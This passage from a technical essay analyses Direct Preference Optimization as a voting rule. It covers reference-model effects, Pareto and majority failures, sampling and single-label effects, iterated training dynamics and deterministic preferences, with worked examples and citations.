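| 5 | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |

As a share of all 1,320 profiles, violations never reach 2% at any β. Holliday and colleagues defend the smaller denominator by arguing that rare violations are hardly reassuring if they are rare only because single annotators rarely matter. That is fair when judging the rule, but a developer who wants to know how many prompts are affected needs the larger denominator.

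The rates peak at intermediate values of β. At β = 0.01 the reference has little weight, and the policy is close to picking the Borda winner outright. An extra annotator who ranks x first cannot stop x from being the Borda winner. At β = 5 the annotators have so little weight that few profiles are sensitive. In between, the reference and the comparisons are often close to balance, so a small shift in their relative strength can decide the outcome. With a uniform reference, violations were negligible.

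Their training runs show the same effects, so the anomalies are not artefacts of the mathematics. At β = 0.1, they trained a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of weights added to the frozen model) on each profile in which the rule moved at least one percentage point of probability. Training reproduced 18 of the 19 predicted involvement violations for Qwen2.5, 20 of 21 for Qwen3 and all 27 for Mistral-Nemo. The predictions matched training noticeably less well when one adapter served many profiles.

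These runs bear only indirectly on the Pareto and majority failures. They confirm the formula that implies the overturning condition, but only on profiles where the comparisons had enough weight to move the model. They do not include the much larger group of profiles where the formula predicts almost no movement and the reference model is most likely to keep a unanimously rejected response on top.

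### How seldom training reverses the reference

Ordinary preference datasets consist mostly of single labelled pairs, so they cannot be used to test the majority axiom, but results on them show how often DPO changes which of two responses is more probable. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one.

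Chen and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of ranking accuracy in 2024, on models that are now old. They found accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets for a range of open models trained with DPO or RLHF. They also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO and tracked individual training pairs. When Pythia's loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the correct order.

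They trace this to the loss. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69, however wrong the reference is. If the rejected response leads by G nats under the reference, the model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βG). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.55 for a lead of 3 nats and 0.13 for a lead of 20. Training can therefore steadily reduce the loss without changing the order of most such pairs.

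This obstacle is separate from the overturning condition, which describes the exact optimum. There, a reference lead survives because the annotators' preference is too weak to outweigh it. Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy the exact optimum would achieve on AlpacaFarm, where they had the share of annotators on each side. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the median over a range of β values was 99%, while the model itself scored 42%. The votes on those pairs were lopsided enough to overturn the reference almost every time, but the trained model was far from the optimum. In the CoVal runs, by contrast, training came very close to the optimum, and the optimum itself left most of the reference in place. A wrong order in a deployed model may come from training that misses the optimum or from the optimum itself, and only the second is a fact about DPO as a voting rule.

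More recent measurements are broadly similar. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. The trained model ordered 55.9% of the evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 60.4% for a variant of the loss that ignores the reference where it favours the rejected response. They also tested three possible reference models on the training pairs. Even the best, which had already had preference training, gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

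Yuan and colleagues blame what they call premature satisfaction. The weight of a pair in the DPO gradient shrinks as the model improves on the reference, even if the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. In their example, the reference favours the rejected response by 3 nats, the model has cut this to 1, and the weight has dropped to 0.12 from an initial 0.5. But the example uses β = 1. At β = 0.1, one of the two values they tried in training, the same pair has a weight of 0.45. At that setting, the effect is substantial only when the reference favours the rejected response by tens of nats, as it often does for whole responses.

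Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, ranking responses by implicit reward and ranking them by probability give the same order for only about half of all pairs. A reward-level test and a policy-level test of the same model can therefore give different results about half the time.

### Which object to judge

RLHF has the same optimum as DPO if its reward model is unrestricted and it uses the same comparisons, reference model and β. The overturning condition, the Pareto failure it permits and the involvement violations therefore all apply to RLHF too. Kim and colleagues describe RLHF as the maximal Borda rule and DPO as a generalisation that adds a penalty, but this contrast holds only for RLHF without the penalty. The reference model makes DPO a different rule from Borda voting, but not from RLHF with the same penalty.

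One can also object that the policy-level test wrongly counts a lead from the reference model as an effect of the voting rule. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) accordingly counts a preference as correctly learned when training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, whatever their starting probabilities. By this standard the reference model no longer matters, and the Borda result holds in full. Halpern and colleagues give the corresponding statement for RLHF, in which a response has the higher Borda score exactly when post-training has multiplied its probability by the larger factor. The standard is modest, since it can be met even when both responses lose probability, as long as the preferred one loses proportionally less.

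Chen and colleagues reject this view because models generate text from π, not from the ratio of π to π_ref, so the order of the probabilities matters more to users than the order of the ratios. Halpern and colleagues likewise hold that alignment ultimately depends on the resulting policy, and that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them.

The reference model is a poor prior over what people prefer, because its probabilities measure how likely a text is to follow the prompt, which depends heavily on length and wording. An excellent answer of 400 words can be many nats behind a poor answer of ten. Yet at β = 0.1, the reference can still outweigh a large majority. The Bayesian reading offers a possible defence of this, since five annotators should not always be able to overturn a prior, however much they agree. That defence would be persuasive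 if the reference probabilities represented a belief about which response is better, rather than about which text is more likely.

But the same fact weakens the policy-level test. Suppose a model can express a good answer in a million equally probable ways and a bad answer in only one, and that it gives the good answer 90% of the time. Each version of the good answer then has a probability of less than one in a million, while the bad answer has a probability of 10%. A test that compares the bad answer with any one version of the good answer will show a Pareto failure, even though users nearly always get the answer that everyone prefers. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length does not solve this, and Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from the resulting distribution.

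Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's own output to a baseline's. They used GPT-4 as the judge and Pythia 2.8B as the model. The two measures rose together early in training, while the model was still close to its reference. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A policy that orders a fixed list of candidate responses correctly may therefore write worse responses of its own, and checking an axiom that refers only to the list would not reveal this.

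## The view that the outcome depends on how comparisons are collected

The Borda result assumes that annotators compared every pair of responses equally often. The majority failure in the five-voter profile also requires several people to have judged the same pair. Real datasets often meet neither condition, because developers tend to collect only one label per pair and the responses compared depend on what a language model is likely to generate. Either factor can change which response DPO favours, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

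### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues try to explain why RLHF works well in practice although it violates nearly every majority axiom. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt, because a second label on every comparison would double the annotation cost. Different people may judge different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. Under this assumption, they prove that Bradley–Terry reward fitting satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. Their theorem is about reward models, but it also holds for DPO's implicit rewards because DPO maximises the same likelihood.

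The proof is short once the balance equations are in place. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the rewards follow the win totals. With one label per pair, beating a rival once means beating it by majority, so the win total is the Copeland score. If the labels on m responses fit a single ranking, the first response has m − 1 wins, the second m − 2 and so on, and the rewards come out in that order. A Condorcet winner has m − 1 wins and every other response has at most m − 2, having lost to the winner. (An unbeaten response also leaves the likelihood without a finite maximum, so "the fitted reward" has to mean a limit here.)

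Many public datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case the majority axiom requires only that the winner be ranked first. Rather than rely on this case, Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 account of its RLHF procedure, in which labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. Labels on that many pairs can contradict each other, and the theorem applies only if they contain a ranking or at least a Condorcet winner. If every label were a coin flip, four responses would produce a consistent ranking 37.5% of the time and a Condorcet winner half the time. For nine responses, the figures are about five in a million and 3.5%. Real labels are surely more orderly than coin flips, and how often the theorem applies depends on how much more orderly they are.

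Sources disagree about what makes majority cycles common. Xiao and colleagues report, citing their earlier work, that with three annotators the chance of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes the growth to the number of annotators instead. That can't be right in general for a fixed set of responses, because when a large number of annotators rank three responses at random, a cycle occurs only about 9% of the time.

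Xiao and colleagues also prove that Bradley–Terry can violate Pareto optimality as they define it. Suppose the three labels put a over b, b over c and c over a. Each response has one win, so all three get the same reward. But the only recorded comparison of a with b favours a, so their definition requires the outcome to place a above b. They point out that no rule can satisfy this axiom in general when labels are cyclic, so the failure is only a weak objection to Bradley–Terry in particular.

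Collecting only one label per pair can also break Pareto optimality in its ordinary sense, where every annotator has a complete ranking. Suppose one annotator ranks x over y over z over w, and another ranks z over w over x over y. Both prefer x to y. If both judged every pair, x would have four wins and y two, and DPO would rank x above y. Suppose instead that each pair gets one label, and that the first annotator compares y with z and w, while the second compares x with z and w. Then y wins both of its comparisons with z and w, and x loses both. The totals are two wins each for y and z and one each for x and w, and the balance equations put y above x by log 3, about 1.10. DPO would favour y even though both annotators prefer x. If each pair is assigned to one of the two annotators at random, this happens one time in 16.

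### A majority of one

The positive theorem has a related weakness. Its majority guarantee applies to the recorded labels, and when each pair has only one label, that majority is one person's opinion. In the five-voter profile, suppose an annotator drawn independently at random labels each pair.

| Recorded labels | Chance | Order of the implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|
| a over b, a over c, b over c | 36% | a, b, c |
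| b over a, a over c, b over c | 24% | b, a, c |
| b over a, c over a, b over c | 16% | b, c, a |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | 24% | all equal |

Whenever the recorded labels form a ranking, DPO follows it, consistent with the theorem. But b comes first 40% of the time, while a, the actual majority's choice, comes first only 36% of the time. If one randomly chosen annotator judges all three pairs instead, there are no cycles and a comes first 60% of the time.

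Both schemes give each response an average number of wins equal to its Borda score. The average matters because a network doesn't fit each prompt in isolation. If people divide in this way on thousands of prompts, and the network treats the corresponding responses alike, its loss pools the single labels as if thousands of people had judged each pair, and the best fit again ranks b first. Single labelling therefore removes the majority failure only to the extent that the model memorises the labels of individual prompts, which developers don't want.

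Some datasets violate the single-label assumption. In CoVal, which Holliday and colleagues used, many annotators rank the same responses. Nearly all its profiles are strongly connected, which is impossible in single-label data with a Condorcet winner. DPO trained on all of these rankings has to aggregate real disagreement, and the theorem does not apply. Keeping one annotator's ranking per prompt would restore the assumption but would discard most of the evidence about what the majority wants.

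Xiao and colleagues concede much of this. They call RLHF's good behaviour largely a by-product of cost limits, and warn that developers who collect several labels per comparison will need to be careful. Their remedy is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The theorem seems a weak explanation of why RLHF works. It shows that the failure disappears when each comparison has only one label, but the people giving the labels disagree as much as before.

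### Which responses reach the annotators

The other argument keeps many annotators per pair and drops the assumption of equal counts. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, suppose that both responses in a comparison come independently from a sampling distribution μ, such as the output of an earlier model. Write P(x, y) for the share of annotators who prefer x to y, with P(x, x) = 1/2. With unlimited data, the implicit rewards at DPO's optimum satisfy, for every response x,

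sum over y of μ(y) · P(x, y) = sum over y of μ(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)).

This is the earlier balance equation with sampling shares as weights. The left side is the chance that x beats a randomly sampled response. Shirali and colleagues had found that DPO orders responses by this score. The equation also determines the sizes of the gaps between them.

For the five-voter profile the scores of the two leading responses are

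score(a) = 0.5 μ(a) + 0.6 μ(b) + 0.6 μ(c),

score(b) = 0.4 μ(a) + 0.5 μ(b) + μ(c).

The shares add up to one, so score(a) − score(b) is 0.1 − 0.5 μ(c). DPO therefore ranks a above b exactly when c makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses. How the remaining responses divide between a and b doesn't affect the order. In the next table, a and b split them equally, and the last column assumes a uniform reference.

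| Share of c in the samples | Reward of a minus reward of b | Odds of a against b at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 8 to 1 |
| 20% | 0 | even |
| 33% | −0.31 | 1 to 21 |
| 50% | −0.76 | 1 to 2,000 |

The same five people, with the same rankings, can produce a model that gives a almost always or almost never, depending on how often c is sampled. Response b leads because all five prefer it to c, and that preference is counted again with each additional sample of c. In practice two sampled texts are rarely identical, so the 20% has to mean the share of responses that resemble c.

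Chen, He and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is independent of the sampling distribution if and only if the annotators' preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. If they fit, the true rewards are optimal under any sampling distribution. Conversely, if nearly all samples compare the same two responses, DPO's optimum must reproduce the annotators' split on that pair. An optimum that is the same for every sampling distribution must therefore reproduce the split on every pair, which means the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, more data from the same sampling distribution only brings DPO closer to an optimum that depends partly on that distribution.

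Unanimous preferences are less vulnerable to unequal sampling, because the earlier Pareto argument for complete rankings still applies. If everyone prefers x to y, the reward gap is at least 2(μ(x) + μ(y)), which equals the earlier 4/m when m responses are sampled equally. The implicit rewards therefore satisfy Pareto optimality under any sampling distribution that gives both responses some chance of appearing. But the guaranteed gap is small for responses that annotators seldom see. If x and y together supply 1% of the samples, it drops to 0.02, and at β = 0.1, y can remain more probable than x if the reference model favors y by just over 0.2 nats.

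### Whether sampling can restore the majority ranking

Since sampling fewer copies of c rescues the majority in one profile, a developer might hope for a sampling rule that always does. Chen, He and colleagues study this for a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues designed to avoid some of DPO's overfitting. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. For each comparison it asks that the winner's log-probability ratio to the reference exceed the loser's by 1/(2β). Its optimum has a closed form,

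π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(score(y)/β) / Z,

so the implicit reward is simply the sampled score. (Chen, He and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of this parameter.)

They prove four results about how IPO ranks responses, each with a uniform reference:

- For any fixed sampling distribution with full support, some preferences have a Condorcet winner that IPO does not rank first.
- For any preferences with a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first.
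- Some preferences have a majority ranking that no sampling distribution with full support can reproduce.
- If the preferences are strongly transitive, IPO reproduces the majority ranking under every sampling distribution.

All four results concern only the order of the sampled scores, and DPO's balance equation puts its rewards in the same order. With a uniform reference, the results therefore carry over to DPO whenever it has a finite optimum, although they were not stated for DPO.

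The counterexample for the first result resembles the five-voter profile, with margins chosen to suit the sampler. Suppose c supplies only 10% of the samples, which would put a first in the original profile. Suppose also that there are 40 annotators, of whom 21 rank a over b over c, 18 rank b over c over a, and one ranks c over b over a. Then 52.5% prefer a to each rival, and 97.5% prefer b to c. Because a's majority is narrower, the share of samples c must supply for b to come first falls from 20% to about 5%, so b comes first again.

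The second result relies on sampling the Condorcet winner almost all the time. Every response's score is then roughly its vote share against the winner, which is one half for the winner and less for everything else. The same idea extends to the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside the group. Some mixture of its members makes each member score at least one half and every outsider less. But the method requires knowing the winner before collecting the data. Chen, He and colleagues suggest estimating preferences from earlier comparisons and leave the procedure to future work. They also argue that competent models already oversample good responses, which is plausible, although a good response may not be the one a majority prefers.

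With four responses, it can be impossible to recover the full majority ranking. Suppose w beats x and y 70% of the time each and z 60% of the time; x beats y 90% of the time and z 80%; and y beats z 55% of the time. The majority ranking is w, x, y, z. Scoring the responses as before gives two conditions: w ranks above x only if w and x together are more than half of the samples, and y ranks above z only if y and z together are more than two-thirds. No sampler can meet both conditions, so neither IPO nor DPO can return the majority ranking.

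Strong transitivity rules out such conflicts. It requires each response to do at least as well against every rival as any lower-ranked response does. Bradley–Terry preferences always have this property. The five-voter profile lacks it, because a is ranked first but beats c with only 60%, while b beats c with 100%. Chen, He and colleagues built 7,497 sets of four responses from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset that scores responses on five qualities such as correctness and verbosity. For each pair, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. About 66% of the sets were strongly transitive, 1.6% were cyclic, and the remaining third were neither. Because these preferences are simulated and not actual votes, the figures show only that sets of this last kind need not be rare.

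IPO and DPO differ more in the sizes of the reward gaps. For IPO with strongly transitive preferences and one further condition, Chen, He and colleagues prove that sampling the favoured responses more often widens the reward gaps between them. They prove a weaker result for DPO, that shifting the sampling slightly towards uniform, or towards the lowest-rewarded response, narrows a weighted average of the gaps, up to an error that is negligible only when the gaps are already large.

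### Training on the model's own responses

Developers increasingly repeat preference training, drawing new responses from the latest model and sometimes using that model as the new reference, so each round's sampling distribution depends on the previous round. In the five-voter profile, this can undo the majority failure. If the three responses are sampled equally at first, β is 0.1 and the reference stays uniform throughout, the first round gives b a probability of 95.5% and c almost none. If all new comparisons use responses from this model, c almost never appears, so the second round follows the 3–2 majority for a over b and gives a about 98%. Over further rounds, the probabilities settle near 97% for a, 2% for b and 1% for c.

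The correction makes the model reflect the unanimous preference for b over c less strongly. Once a dominates the samples, annotators rarely see b or c, and the reward gap between them shrinks from 1.55 to about 0.07. Response b ends up only twice as probable as c, compared with about five million times as probable after the first round. The correction also doesn't work at every β. At β = 5, the model stays so close to the uniform reference that c keeps more than a quarter of the samples, and b remains first.

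Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, analyse the continuous version, in which every training step uses fresh samples from the current model and the reference stays fixed. They show that IPO's optimum is then the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither can gain by changing. Each policy's score is the probability that annotators prefer its response, minus a KL penalty for leaving the reference. DPO trained in this way has a different objective. With two responses, the two methods share a solution only if annotators split evenly. For a split of p to 1 − p, the reward gap is p − 1/2 under IPO and log(p/(1 − p)) under DPO, so at 60% the gaps are 0.1 and 0.41. Calandriello and colleagues show that when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the usual RLHF solution is also a stationary point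 of online DPO.

### Cycling and collapse

Chen, He and colleagues give the loop two settings. A share λ of the new samples comes from the current model, and the rest comes from a fixed distribution. An exponent α between 0 and 1 controls how far the reference follows the current model, from not at all (α = 0) to full replacement each round (α = 1). One round of DPO then sets

log π_new(y) = α log π_current(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant,

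where r comes from the balance equation with the current sampling shares.

Their first DPO result concerns rock–paper–scissors preferences, in which each of three responses beats the next with probability 1/2 + d. With a uniform original reference and uniform fixed samples, giving each response a third is a fixed point of the loop. It is unstable, and the model's probabilities keep rotating around it, if

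α² + 16 d² λ² / (3β²) > 1.

In the cyclic profile where two-thirds of annotators prefer each response to the next, d is 1/6. At β = 0.1, even with a fixed reference, cycling begins once more than 26% of the samples come from the current model. With α = 1, any positive λ causes cycling. IPO's condition has 1/3 in place of 16/3, so it remains stable with a β four times smaller, consistent with its smaller reward gaps near an even split. The majority axiom permits any outcome for a cycle, so cycling does not violate it, but the response the final model favours depends on the round at which the developer stops.

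They also prove that the DPO loop converges for any preferences if α and λ/β are small enough. The guarantee is very conservative. For three responses, uniform fixed samples and β = 0.1, it applies only if less than about 0.3% of the samples come from the current model. They also simulated the IPO version for 3,000 rounds on the HelpSteer preferences, with λ = 0.5, and found that oscillations in the cyclic sets grew on average as α rose or β fell. These simulations iterate the formula on four responses and don't train a language model.

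Strongly transitive preferences lead to collapse instead. Assume that each response also does strictly better than the next against at least one rival. For α = 1, Chen, He and colleagues prove that DPO's probability for the top response tends to one. For α below 1 the model keeps some variety, but the top response's share comes arbitrarily close to one as β(1 − α) shrinks. Bradley–Terry preferences make the mechanism easy to see, because the rewards are then the same in every round. The log-odds between x and y settle at

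log(π_ref(x)/π_ref(y)) + (r(x) − r(y)) / (β(1 − α)).

This is the result of a single round with β(1 − α) in place of β. A developer who chooses a cautious β = 1 but updates the reference towards the model with α = 0.9 ends up with the same result as one round at β = 0.1. With α = 1, the favourite's odds grow without limit. On a 60–40 split at β = 1, they grow by a factor of 1.5 each round, so ten rounds raise the favourite's probability from 50% to 98%.

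Collapse satisfies the majority axiom, since the surviving response is the one that majorities prefer. It can also correct the Pareto failure that a lopsided reference causes. If α = 1 and some samples always come from a fixed distribution that includes both responses, a unanimous preference adds at least a fixed amount to the log-odds in every round and eventually overcomes any reference lead. With four responses, half the samples drawn uniformly and β = 0.1, that amount is 5 nats, so a lead of 20 nats disappears within four rounds. The same loop also removes the reference's variety, including the answers that a large minority preferred.

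## What happens when preferences in the data are deterministic

Preferences in the data are deterministic when every recorded comparison of a given pair has the same winner. The DPO loss may then have no finite minimiser, in which case training pushes some probabilities towards zero whatever β is. This degenerate optimum is normal for datasets with one pair of responses per prompt and one label per pair. It also changes the conclusions about the Pareto and majority axioms, because the reference model may lose all its influence, whereas it can overturn a unanimous preference when the optimum is finite.

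### Two responses with a consistent winner

Suppose x and y are the only responses and x wins every comparison. The loss on each comparison is −log σ(g), where the gap g is the implicit reward of x minus that of y. The loss falls from 0.69 at g = 0 to 0.007 at g = 5 and 0.00005 at g = 10, and it keeps falling as g grows, so no finite gap is optimal. The gap is β times the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds towards x. With β and the reference model fixed, it can grow without limit only if the probability of y goes to zero.

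In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first posted in 2023), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues use this example to argue that DPO is prone to overfitting. They say the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty. The table shows this for a uniform reference policy.

| Share who prefer x | Optimal reward gap | Odds of x at β = 1 | Odds of x at β = 5 |
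|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 9,999 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At β = 5 the penalty still works well at 99.99%. It fails completely only at 100%.

The cause is the logarithmic scale of the rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues study a general objective that maximises the average of some function Ψ of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO and RLHF both correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). On this scale, a rise from 99% to 99.6% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%, and a probability of 100% maps to infinity. The penalty for putting all the probability on x is β · log(1/π_ref(x)), which is finite, so an infinite reward gap always outweighs it.

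People seldom all prefer the same response, but a small sample of annotators often agrees. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% for x over y. If three annotators label the pair, all three choose x with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three choose y with probability 0.008, so more than half of such pairs look deterministic. At β = 5 and with a uniform reference, the optimum for the true preference would give x a probability of 57%, but three labels for x raise it to 100%. The chance that all labels agree falls to 33% with five labels and to 2% with 17, about the average number of annotators in CoVal. A single label always looks deterministic, and in a fifth of cases it makes the model put all its probability on y, the response that four people in five reject.

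### When a finite optimum exists

With more than two responses, a single deterministic pair is not enough to cause the problem. Ford showed that Bradley–Terry strengths are finite and unique when the comparisons are strongly connected, and Holliday and colleagues note that this condition carries over to DPO through the change of variables.

Suppose the comparisons are not strongly connected. Then one can split the responses into an upper and a lower group such that nothing in the lower group ever beat anything in the upper group. Adding a positive constant to every reward in the upper group leaves the loss on comparisons within each group unchanged and lowers the loss on comparisons between the groups, because the upper group won them all. A larger constant always lowers the loss further, so there is no finite optimum. If nobody compared the two groups, the constant makes no difference, and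 there are infinitely many optima. When the comparisons are strongly connected, the lower group won at least one comparison for every possible split, and the loss on that comparison grows roughly in proportion to the constant.

The five-voter profile escapes for this reason, although all five annotators prefer b to c. Lowering c's reward improves the fit to the eight comparisons that c lost, but the loss on those comparisons totals only about 1.7 at the optimum, so lowering the reward further can reduce it by at most that much. Two annotators preferred c to a, and each further nat of reduction in c's reward eventually adds almost 2 to the loss on those two comparisons. The gap between the rewards of b and c therefore settles at 1.55.

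Now let the two dissenters rank b over a over c instead of b over c over a.

| Pair | Original profile | Changed profile |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| a against c | 3–2 | 5–0 |
| b against c | 5–0 | 5–0 |

Response c no longer wins anything, so its probability goes to zero for every β and every reference. The choice between a and b stays regular. As the comparisons with c become perfectly predicted, they stop affecting the other rewards, and the 3–2 split gives a a strength 1.5 times that of b. In the limit,

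π(a)/π(b) = 1.5^(1/β) · π_ref(a)/π_ref(b).

Training gives a and b the same probabilities as if c had never been a candidate. The reference still affects how probability is split between a and b, but it no longer affects c. For example, if the reference gives 1% to a, 9% to b and 90% to c, training at β = 1 reduces c to zero and leaves a with 14% and b with 86%.

Holliday and colleagues extend their voting rule to such profiles in the same way, provided at least one annotator has strictly compared each pair. They take the top group, which is the smallest set of responses whose members never lost to a response outside it. If the group contains a single response, that response gets all the probability. Otherwise, they apply the usual formula to the top group alone, with the reference probabilities rescaled to add up to one, and give every other response zero probability. The extended rule describes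 what DPO approaches, though they point out that it is no longer strictly equivalent to DPO, since the DPO loss has no minimiser for these profiles.

Of the 1,399 CoVal profiles, 79 (5.6%) fall outside the finite case. In a dataset with two responses and one label per prompt, every prompt falls outside it.

### Small experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained policies over three responses without a language model. In the first experiment, each pair of responses had one label, and the labels ranked a above b above c. They trained for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser and repeated this with ten random seeds. DPO moved all the probability to a at every β they tried.

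The only other pattern of three single labels is a cycle, with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a. They did not train on this pattern, but it gives all three responses the same reward, so DPO returns the reference model unchanged, again at every β. Reversing one label can therefore change the trained model from one that doesn't depend on the reference model to an exact copy of it.

In the second experiment, one response, c, never wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO sends its probability to zero regardless of β, and they consider this case much more common in practice. When there are many possible responses and little data, most responses appear once or twice, and many never win. However, in the dataset they print, a and b each beat the other once, and c is never compared with either. The DPO loss would then not depend on c. The runs presumably included at least one comparison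 that c lost, which would make the result match the theory.

A third experiment uses near-certain preferences among four responses. The first response beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the others 75% of the time, while the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that DPO picks the first response at β = 0.1, and they attribute this to the 99% preference skewing the rewards. But this can't be DPO's exact optimum if all pairs are equally common, because with a uniform reference DPO follows the Borda order, and the fourth response has a Borda score of 2.25 against 1.49 for the first. The first response could rank above the fourth only if the second made up more than half of the samples. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that near-certain preferences distort the order of DPO's rewards. The claim that certainty disables the KL penalty is much better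 supported, because it follows from the loss itself.

### The axioms in the limit

When annotators give complete rankings, the degenerate limit removes only Pareto-dominated responses. If no response outside the top group ever beat a member of it, then every annotator prefers every member to every outsider. An outsider's higher probability under the reference policy cannot reverse this order, whatever β is. The outsiders' probabilities all go to zero, but if one group of them always beats another, the ratio of the winners' probabilities to the losers' still grows without limit.

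A unanimous preference inside the top group has no such protection. Suppose the original five-voter profile also includes a response d that all five annotators rank last. All five then prefer b to both c and d. The limit removes d under every reference. But c remains in the top group because it sometimes beats a, and at β = 0.1, c stays more probable than b if the reference favors c over b by 15.5 nats. The policy-level Pareto failure therefore depends both on how many people agree and on whether a chain of preferences leads back from the rejected response to the preferred one.

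The majority failure can also persist. With d gone, the other three responses have the same strengths as before, so with a uniform reference b still comes first, although a is the Condorcet winner. The changed profile, in which the dissenters rank b over a over c, avoids the failure only because c drops out and the order of a and b then follows the 3–2 majority between them.

With single-label data, by contrast, a Condorcet winner has won every comparison it took part in, so it forms the top group by itself and receives all the probability in the limit. DPO therefore ranks it first at the policy level as well as the reward level, even if the reference made it a hundred nats less probable than a rival. If there is no Condorcet winner, the top group has at least three members, and the reference and β still affect how the probability is divided among them. The favourable majority result for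 single labels therefore holds at the policy level exactly where no regularisation remains in the limit.

Xiao and colleagues' proof of the single-label theorem for rewards does not address the missing optimum. They set the derivative of the loss to zero for each response and compare the resulting equations. For a response that won all m − 1 of its comparisons, the equation requires m − 1 values of the logistic function to add up to m − 1. Each value is below 1 when the rewards are finite, so the equation has no solution. The proof therefore assumes an optimum that does not exist in any case where the theorem guarantees a winner. Later in the paper, in a proof about a single annotator's ranking, they handle this problem more carefully by replacing each certain preference between neighbours in the ranking with a probability of 1 − ε. The top response's probability goes to one as ε shrinks.

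The theorem itself can be rescued. Add a small penalty to the loss, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared rewards, with λ > 0. A finite optimum now always exists, and with one comparison per pair the balance equation becomes

W(x) + 1/2 = f(r(x)) + λ · r(x),

where W(x) is the number of wins and f is the same increasing function as in the Borda argument. The right side increases with r(x), so the rewards follow the win totals for every λ, however small. Training without a penalty gives the same order. DPO starts at the reference model, where all implicit rewards are zero. In the tabular setting with small gradient steps, a response with more wins immediately moves ahead of one with fewer. If their rewards ever became equal again, the next step would separate them in the same direction. The order is therefore correct throughout training, although the rewards never settle.

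### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of responses in the data. If annotators compared a with b and never saw c, the loss does not constrain c. For example, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, if training has made a 10^20 times as probable as b, the loss is 0.01 whether a has 99% of the probability and c has 1%, or a has 1% and c has 99%.

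Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work through this problem for IPO, their alternative to DPO, with an example in which infinitely many policies minimise the loss because the reference policy covers three responses and the sampling distribution only two. They restore a unique optimum by assuming that the sampling distribution covers every response the reference policy can produce. This assumption may hold for unlimited data, but no finite dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of the texts a language model can write, so real comparisons are never strongly connected over the whole set of possible texts.

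The probabilities of the unseen responses therefore depend on how training changes the scores. In the tabular setting, each gradient step raises a's score, lowers b's by the same amount and leaves c's unchanged. The probability of a always rises, and c gains at most part of what b loses. A neural network can't change the scores this independently. Suppose a and b are similar texts, and the network can lower b's score by 2t only by also lowering a's by t, while c's stays the same. The score of the preferred response, a, still rises relative to b's, so the loss falls. If each response starts with a probability of one third, t = 5 leaves a with 0.7%, b with 0.005% and c with 99.3%.

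Deterministic labels make this worse. If five annotators split 3–2 in favor of a over b, training at β = 1 stops at t = 0.41, where c has a probability of 47%. If all five prefer a, the loss keeps falling as t grows, so t increases without limit and c's probability approaches 100%.

Several groups have observed that DPO can lower the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses together, an effect often called likelihood displacement. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs an example in which DPO makes every response in the preference data less probable than under the reference policy. The paper attributes this to a restricted policy class. When the rewards of different responses cannot vary freely, fitting the data can extrapolate high rewards to responses outside it. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) similarly traces the problem to a model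 maximising its own implicit reward on responses that the data cover poorly.

The problem can also be stated in terms of what performance guarantees require of the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses concentrability coefficients, which measure how much more often a policy produces some responses than they appear in the data. It describes DPO's guarantees as depending on coverage of all policies. A method that avoids over-optimisation needs the data to cover only the single policy it is compared with. This is a much weaker requirement, because covering every policy means covering every text that some policy might favour.

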